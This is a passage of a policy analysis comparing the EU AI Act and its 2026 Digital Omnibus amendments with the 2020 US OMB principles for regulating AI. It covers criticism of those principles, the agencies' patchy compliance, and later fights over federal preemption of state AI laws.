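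Recruitment stayed on the high-risk list. A system on that list can be exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool for ranking applicants does. But the 2024 text lets the developer of a recruitment tool carry out the conformity assessment itself. This is considerably weaker, and cheaper for the developer, than the "objective" check the Commission had in mind in 2020.

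The Act also covers general-purpose models, which other companies use to build AI systems. The white paper had no rules for these models. Its test began with a sector and a use, and a model that can write code, answer medical questions and rank résumés has no single sector or use. Under the Act, providers of such models must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

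By then the EU had begun to retreat on timing and some details. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reported. The white paper had raised the same idea, asking whether to ease the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act itself. Under the proposal, high-risk requirements would start once technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in case the standards were late, as the law firm CMS explained in *Digital omnibus on AI*. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk requirements would have started to apply.

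| Date | What applies under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, apart from those that the EU postponed |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk AI, including recruitment tools (originally 2 August 2026) |
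| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The two dates for the high-risk rules come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the date of the new bans comes from Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as high-risk on that basis. It replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. This could help an employer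 check whether its screening software disadvantages an ethnic minority.

The delay gives American critics a better argument than Kratsios had in 2020. A developer cannot prepare efficiently for an assessment when the standards it must meet are unfinished. The EU has in effect admitted this, but it has not accepted that the requirements themselves are wrong. It kept the recruitment rules, with a later date, and legislators added bans in the same regulation.

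### The transatlantic argument since 2025

American officials have become much blunter. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Kratsios (2025) told Asian and Pacific governments in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* that they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or make a deal for American technology. Before the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he told NBC News that burdensome rules like the AI Act were "an absolute disaster".

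His policy position has changed less than his tone. Fox News quotes him as saying that "complete de-regulation" would not fully realise AI's benefits either, because the public has to trust the technology. According to the White House's text of his remarks at a summit in India in February 2026, he again favoured regulating AI by use and sector, and rejected any "global governance of AI".

In September 2026 the United States hosted the technology ministers of the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Kratsios presented the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). This closely resembles Vought's 2020 remark that many AI applications raise no novel issues. The ministers reached consensus on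 the principles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), but their agreement did not commit the EU to repeal anything.

Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the Act falls hardest on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe. American companies may well pay the most to comply, but that does not show discrimination. A European company selling the same system has the same duties, and American companies also earn the most from the market that the rules govern.

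European officials have answered partly by defending their right to regulate. In September 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, sent the US Congress a letter defending EU digital laws. PYMNTS's *Virkkunen Says EU Digital Laws Protect Rights* (2025) reported that she also promised to keep enforcing them "for our kids, citizens and businesses". Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the claim that EU rules stifle innovation in an interview for Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026).

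At Chapel Hill, Virkkunen was more conciliatory. She told Axios, for *EU tech chief* (2026), that the two sides often address the same concerns, Europe through legislation and America through state laws and court cases. Stan found some support for this in the preceding weeks' news, which included a settlement with 51 attorneys general in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The case shows that American courts can force changes to a product, but it concerned social media and is little evidence about high-risk AI.

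Virkkunen's comparison also leaves out timing, the point on which the two sides differed most in 2020. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and applicants rejected by software must first find out that software was involved. The AI Act should eventually spare them some of that work by requiring developers to test the software before selling it. Until December 2027, though, rejected applicants in Europe, too, must rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

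## Were the principles toothless?

American critics complained that the ten principles were too vague to protect anybody, and also that they would keep agencies from writing rules people needed. Both could be true, because the memo addressed only regulators. It could be too loose to require anything of companies and still give officials reasons to hesitate before writing rules.

### Too vague to protect people

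Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Kratsios in January 2020 that the guidance was "insufficient" and "little more than gauzy generalities". He found only a passing reference to privacy and a cursory discussion of civil rights, according to *Senator Bennet Slams White House AI Strategy* (2020), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. He also complained that the White House had set no spending targets or metrics and allocated no extra money.

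The complaint about money applies better to the administration's overall AI strategy than to a memo on regulation, since OMB cannot appropriate funds. The complaint about metrics is stronger. Vought gave agencies no way to measure whether they were protecting people better, and he did not add one later. Even in the final memo's new passages on privacy and discrimination, he did not tell any agency to act.

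Lynne Parker replied that the principles were "intentionally high-level". She told reporters, in remarks published by Federal News Network, that agencies would apply them to their own sectors because the White House wanted to avoid "one-size-fits-all blanket regulation". This is a good reason not to put technical requirements in the memo, since no single error rate could suit both drones and medical devices. But Parker's answer left the detail to the agencies, so its strength depended on the work they went on to do.

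Supporters saw the same gap. Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* welcomed the attention to public participation, discrimination and transparency. It described the principles as a framework for later rules or legislation, but noted that the memo had the force of neither. The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House AI Principles a Boon for American Innovation* (2020) called the guidelines "an excellent starting point" but found them least helpful on building public trust. It also warned that companies could capture voluntary standards and sector frameworks, because those companies would supply much of the expertise, and recommended that agencies hire more technical talent.

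Two former Obama advisers were also partly supportive in interviews with VentureBeat. Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, was pleased that the principles mentioned civil liberties and non-discrimination, though she found little that was new. She objected to the emphasis on avoiding overregulation, arguing that some rules help innovative companies. R. David Edelman of MIT said the people he talked to worried most about underregulation, by which he mainly meant outdated policies. He did not think they were calling for new restrictions on AI. Both advisers thought the principles' effect would depend on whether agencies took the mandate seriously.

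### Strong enough to discourage a rule

Administration officials told reporters that the principles were the first "binding document" to hold agencies accountable for how they regulate private AI. According to Federal News Network, Kratsios said agencies proposing a rule would have to demonstrate to the White House that they had met all ten principles. That requirement is stricter than the memo, in which Vought only asked agencies to consider the principles.

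Martijn Rasser of the Center for New American Security, a defence think tank, thought the combination of vagueness and White House review was dangerous. "Anything that an agency produces could be shut down, given the vagueness," he told *Wired*, in a remark that The Washington Times (2020) repeated. He added that it would be easy to lobby against a proposal. For example, a company that disliked a disclosure rule could argue that it was too rigid under the sixth principle, even if the agency had written it to satisfy the eighth. Knight (2020), who covered the launch for *Wired* in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, also wrote that the principles "might deter regulation".

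John Frank Weaver, a technology lawyer, made both complaints about the draft. His *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2020) praised its values but said they would have little tangible effect unless agencies followed them with rules. He worried that a series of "baby steps" would give decision makers the impression that much of the work was done. He also predicted a "chilling effect" on regulators. If the Federal Trade Commission wanted to treat it as unfair for a company to refuse people an audit of its automated decisions about them, Weaver argued, the memo would first require the commission to show that the benefits outweighed any harm to innovation. This would take time and make non-regulatory approaches more attractive. He compared the situation with the Industrial Revolution, when laws on child labour and workplace safety took a century to arrive, partly because governments were reluctant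 to interfere with growth.

The commission is an awkward example because it is an independent agency. The draft did not address it, and OIRA did not then review its rules. The argument works better for the Department of Transportation or the Food and Drug Administration, but Clinton's 1993 order already required these agencies to weigh costs and benefits, so the memo made an existing hurdle somewhat higher. Weaver also took the draft to mean that agencies could consider a rule only if it was necessary to foster innovation, but the wording also let them decide that a rule was necessary for other reasons.

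Alex Engler made the most detailed case against the final memo in his commentary for Brookings. He approved of its risk-based, sector-specific approach and its support for technical standards, but thought Vought spent too much of the memo on removing barriers and too little on harms. Vought had written that many AI applications raise no novel issues. Engler replied that many others do, because AI can systematise discrimination, enable corporate surveillance and make it harder for people to seek redress. He also doubted that OIRA's small staff had the expertise to judge AI rules.

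Engler described the principles as a checklist to clear before any new rule, which closely matches what Kratsios had told reporters. Engler thought Biden's appointees might use the agency plans to start "an unprecedented degree of action", but he also saw a real risk that the memo would help preserve the status quo.

### What the agencies did

The agency plans were due in May 2021. In October and November 2022, three Stanford researchers searched for them at 41 agencies and found five (Lawrence, Cui and Ho 2023, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*). They checked the web address that OMB had prescribed, the rest of each agency's website, the government's AI.gov library and the wider web. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had not published a plan, and neither had the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development.

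The five plans varied greatly. The health department listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section, and its public notice, the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), was one sentence saying it had no information to give. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote in its plan, EPA (2021), that it had "no explicit statutory authority" to issue regulations on AI.

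Answers of "None" may be accurate, since OMB's template asked only about statutes specific to AI. The health department listed 11 by including statutes that apply to AI indirectly, so the gap partly reflects how each agency read the question. Lawrence and colleagues also credit the health department's earlier work on an AI strategy and the Food and Drug Administration's action plan for medical devices.

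The researchers counted only public documents, so an agency that sent OMB a plan without posting it would count as having none, although agencies were required to post their plans. There was also no public list of the agencies that had to reply. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee for one and got no answer, so they made their own, which included 19 independent regulators. Some of the 36 agencies without a plan may not have been required to submit one.

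The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asking 23 large civilian agencies about their duties and examining their documents.

| | Lawrence and colleagues | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Date of findings | November 2022 | September 2023 |
| Agencies examined | 41 | 23 |
| Agencies treated as owing a plan | All 41 | The 6 that reported having authority to regulate AI |
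| Plans found | 5: Energy, Environmental Protection, Health, International Development, Veterans Affairs | 2: Health, Justice |
| Share with a plan | 12% | 33% |

Only the health department is on both lists. The Stanford team also found plans from four other agencies, but those agencies told GAO that they had no regulatory authority over AI, so the auditors did not expect plans from them. Both studies found that most of the agencies they expected to have a plan had none, though neither percentage is an exact measure of compliance.

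Sixteen agencies, including the departments of Labor and of Housing and Urban Development, reported that they had no authority over AI. Yet Engler had named the Labor Department among those that would need to examine how algorithms affect pay and workplace safety. He had also criticised a housing rule that, in his view, made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them. A department whose rules can decide such a case has some power over AI, even if no statute it enforces mentions the technology.

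GAO also found that OSTP had designated 14 of the 23 agencies as subject to the requirement without telling them, which helped explain the silence. OSTP officials thought agencies on the White House's AI committee should have known, but conceded that there was no record of any notification. One agency told the auditors it was "likely" covered. Of the four that admitted owing a plan but had none, the Interior Department cited a lack of resources, and Homeland Security had set up a working group without a timetable. Transportation sent its plan to OMB in April 2024, almost three years late, according to GAO's follow-up. The other three promised theirs by the end of that year.

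Lawrence and colleagues blame the poor response mainly on a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by unclear instructions. They do not rule out that agencies expected a policy issued late in a president's term not to last. The administration issued the final memo nine weeks before leaving office.

This evidence supports the complaint about vagueness more than the complaint about deterrence. Parker had said that agencies would supply the detail, but most did not. Neither the Stanford team nor GAO names a rule that an agency dropped or changed because of the memo, though neither set out to look for one. Engler's housing example is not such a case either, because the department finalised that rule in September 2020, two months before the final memo, and he did not attribute it to the draft. Some deterrence may have gone unnoticed, since an agency that decides against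 starting a rule leaves little evidence. But agencies that did not know the memo's requirements applied to them are unlikely to have given up many rules because of it.

### The memo under Biden and in Trump's second term

Biden left the memo in place, though on his first day in office he revoked two Trump orders on cutting regulation that Vought had cited in it. GAO was still pressing agencies to comply in 2024. That June, in *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed using the memo for almost the opposite of its original purpose. It wanted agencies to complete the inventory of their legal powers and then plan how to use them. OMB does not appear to have rescinded the memo since, so it probably remains in effect as guidance, though there is little sign that anyone enforces it.

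Biden's own main AI policy was an executive order issued in October 2023, which set more than 100 requirements for federal agencies by GAO's count. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later issued an order on removing barriers to AI.

That spring OMB replaced two Biden-era memos on how the government uses and buys AI, a subject Vought had left out in 2020, so the new memos did not replace M-21-06. They "share the same DNA" as Biden's policies, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that under the new memos agencies had until April 2026 to bring every high-impact system into compliance or shut it down. Agencies that ignored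 M-21-06 faced no such consequence.

Several of the people behind the 2020 principles returned to government in 2025. Vought became OMB's director again, Kratsios took over OSTP, and Parker became his principal deputy. The White House also revived some of their ideas. In July 2025 it published *America's AI Action Plan*, along with orders on exports, data centres and federal procurement, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The plan directed OMB to work with agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. In 2020 Vought had asked agencies to list such barriers, but only a handful had published an answer. This time OSTP was also to ask businesses and the public which rules hindered AI.

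### Overriding state laws

The idea that grew most was federal action against state AI laws. In 2020 Vought merely allowed agencies to use their existing authority against burdensome state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation already wanted more, arguing that California's privacy law had set an onerous standard for the whole country.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Health Law Advisor's *Governing Health AI Development and Adoption* describes the order as seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC, which had publicised Bennet's letter, has since contested every federal attempt at preemption. The title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends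 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summarises its position. EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot displace a state law, but an agency with authority from Congress sometimes can.

Members of Congress tried again in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page Great American AI Act would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too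 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft combined the national market Vought wanted with a kind of oversight he had not proposed. Vought's own draft had left out general AI, but six years later legislators from both parties were willing to name the companies building general-purpose systems and send in auditors.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and states had continued to write their own. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has required employers since that month to tell people when AI is used in hiring, and it forbids uses that discriminate. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main court fight concerns Colorado, which in 2024 passed the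 first broad state law on high-risk AI.

Job applicants in Illinois thus have a right to know about screening software, a right that no federal agency created under the 2020 principles. But a company that recruits nationally has to follow several sets of rules, as Vought and the business groups had feared. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections to leave this patchwork in place for now, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. To write such a standard, Congress would have to decide which aspects of AI need a single national rule, a question that Vought left to the agencies.
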